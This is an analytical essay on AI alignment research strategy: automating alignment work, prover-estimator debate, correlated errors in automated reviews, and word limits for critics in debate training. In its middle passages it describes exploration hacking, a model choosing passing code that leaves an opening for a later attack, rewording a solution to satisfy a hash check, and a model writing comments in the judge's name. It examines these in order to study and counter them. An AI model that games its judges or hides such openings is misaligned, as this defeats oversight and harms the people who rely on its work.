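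Anthropic argued on its Alignment Science blog in August 2026 that reducing known alignment failures, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks, is a good place to start automating research, because public benchmarks can measure success, human researchers' time is the main bottleneck, and the work is comparatively safe to hand over. By contrast, it counts scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise.

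Debate training falls on both sides of that line. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, an agent could run hundreds of small experiments on word limits, numbers of turns and types of critic, and measure the model's accuracy each time. No benchmark could show whether the best setting would also work on questions without known answers. Agents would greatly speed up experimenters' work, but they wouldn't settle that question, on which experimenters and theorists disagree.

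Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that even AI agents with no wish to sabotage research could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong. Much alignment research consists of what they call fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers would miss some errors and could also combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

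A simple case shows how the second mistake could happen. Three studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting that a method works. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If their errors all come from a scoring program that one agent wrote for all three, they will all be wrong one time in ten, and a reader who sees three agreeing reports may not notice the difference.

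Pfau and Irving are two of that paper's authors, and they also helped found an organisation that depends on automation. Resolution acknowledges the conflict of interest and isn't confident that automation will work in time. Its answer is to use proofs and experiments to check each other. That is sensible, but proofs and experiments built on the same bad definition can both miss the flaw.

### If debate doesn't work out

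All of this spending could be wasted if debate turns out to be the wrong method. A commenter on UK AISI's 2025 agenda didn't expect debate to "pan out", but was glad that the team had still found subproblems that would be broadly useful. The team agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. Working through the safety case had also persuaded UK AISI that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than it had thought, which it found encouraging because that part may be tractable.

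The reply is convincing for some of the questions. Exploration hacking threatens any reinforcement learning, with or without an opponent. So does what UK AISI calls exploitable search, in which a task has many acceptable answers and a model picks the one that serves some other purpose. For example, thousands of programs might pass the same tests, and a model could always choose one that leaves an opening for a later attack. UK AISI mentions a possible fix: accept only solutions whose text has a particular hash, a short scrambled code computed from the text. But a model could keep rewording its chosen solution until the hash matched, so the fix needs to restrict the choices that matter, not the wording.

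Other questions, such as how large Bob has to be in prover-estimator debate, would lose nearly all their value if nobody used debate. A funder who doubts debate should therefore support the questions that would stay useful without it, and leave the others to people who believe in it.

Some of the experimental work could also be useful without debate. Google DeepMind's finding that a model learned to write comments in the judge's name concerns ordinary training with an AI judge, which companies may use whether or not they adopt debate. Findings about the best length for a critique are useful only where there is a critic.

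### Experiments and theorems designed together

UK AISI's lists already include questions that need both theoretical and empirical researchers, such as how to test whether a given subject provides the independent evidence that makes an argument stable.

A theorist and a researcher in a field such as medicine could choose questions that large trials have since settled, have a model list the earlier studies on each side, and measure how often those studies were wrong together. Even a weak correlation matters, because averaging 99 papers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 with one another is only about as informative as averaging nine independent papers.

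The result could be used directly in the protocol. In the earlier example of the sensitivity rules, 66 of 99 papers supported a claim and the sensitivity was about 3.9. Alice could add a sub-claim that the method shared by all the papers is sound. A single lie about this would overturn the conclusion, so the sub-claim gets a weight of 1 and the sensitivity rises to about 4.9. Each further shared assumption adds one more. With five of them at each of three levels, about one run in 700 would catch a careful liar, compared with about one in 60 without them. Experiments would show how many such assumptions a typical field has, and so whether the theorem is useful there. The work needs no training runs and could fit within one of the fund's smaller grants.

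Another question, from the UK AISI page on learning theory, is whether debaters should have to follow consistency rules that they can check each other against. The hypothesis is that each new rule eliminates a larger share of false arguments than of true ones. If each rule removed 20% of the remaining false arguments and 5% of the remaining true ones, ten rules would leave about 11% of the false arguments and 60% of the true ones.

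UK AISI wants someone to state this precisely and test it. The test should include obfuscated arguments, which a consistency rule may not flag. It should also continue through training, because the benefit would disappear if a model learned to write only the false arguments that survive.

Theorists could also start from a failure that experimenters have already seen. The newest protocols give Bob no chance to make a counterargument, and UK AISI has asked for rules that restore that chance. Later experiments suggest that a single critique provides most of debate's benefit, and that a critic who can write at length makes the judge unreliable. It would be useful to prove how much a critic can write before honesty stops being the best strategy.

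This crude example uses invented numbers. Bob needs at least 40 words to explain a real error, and the judge then rejects the wrong solution 90% of the time. When the solution is correct, each word he writes adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance that the judge rejects it. With a limit of 100 words, the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so Alice has a strong reason to be right. With a limit of 400 words, the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and still 10% of wrong ones, and at 450 words Alice gains nothing by being right.

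This model predicts that debate training will work about equally well over a range of moderate word limits and collapse above that range, which is roughly what Google DeepMind saw. An outside group could test this by training an open model with several limits and two judges of different quality, on problems where the researchers know the shortest valid objection. The collapse should come at a lower limit for the judge that is easier to sway. If it does, a developer could measure how easily its judge is swayed by empty criticism of solutions the developer knows are correct, and use the result to set the word limit before training on questions whose answers nobody knows.
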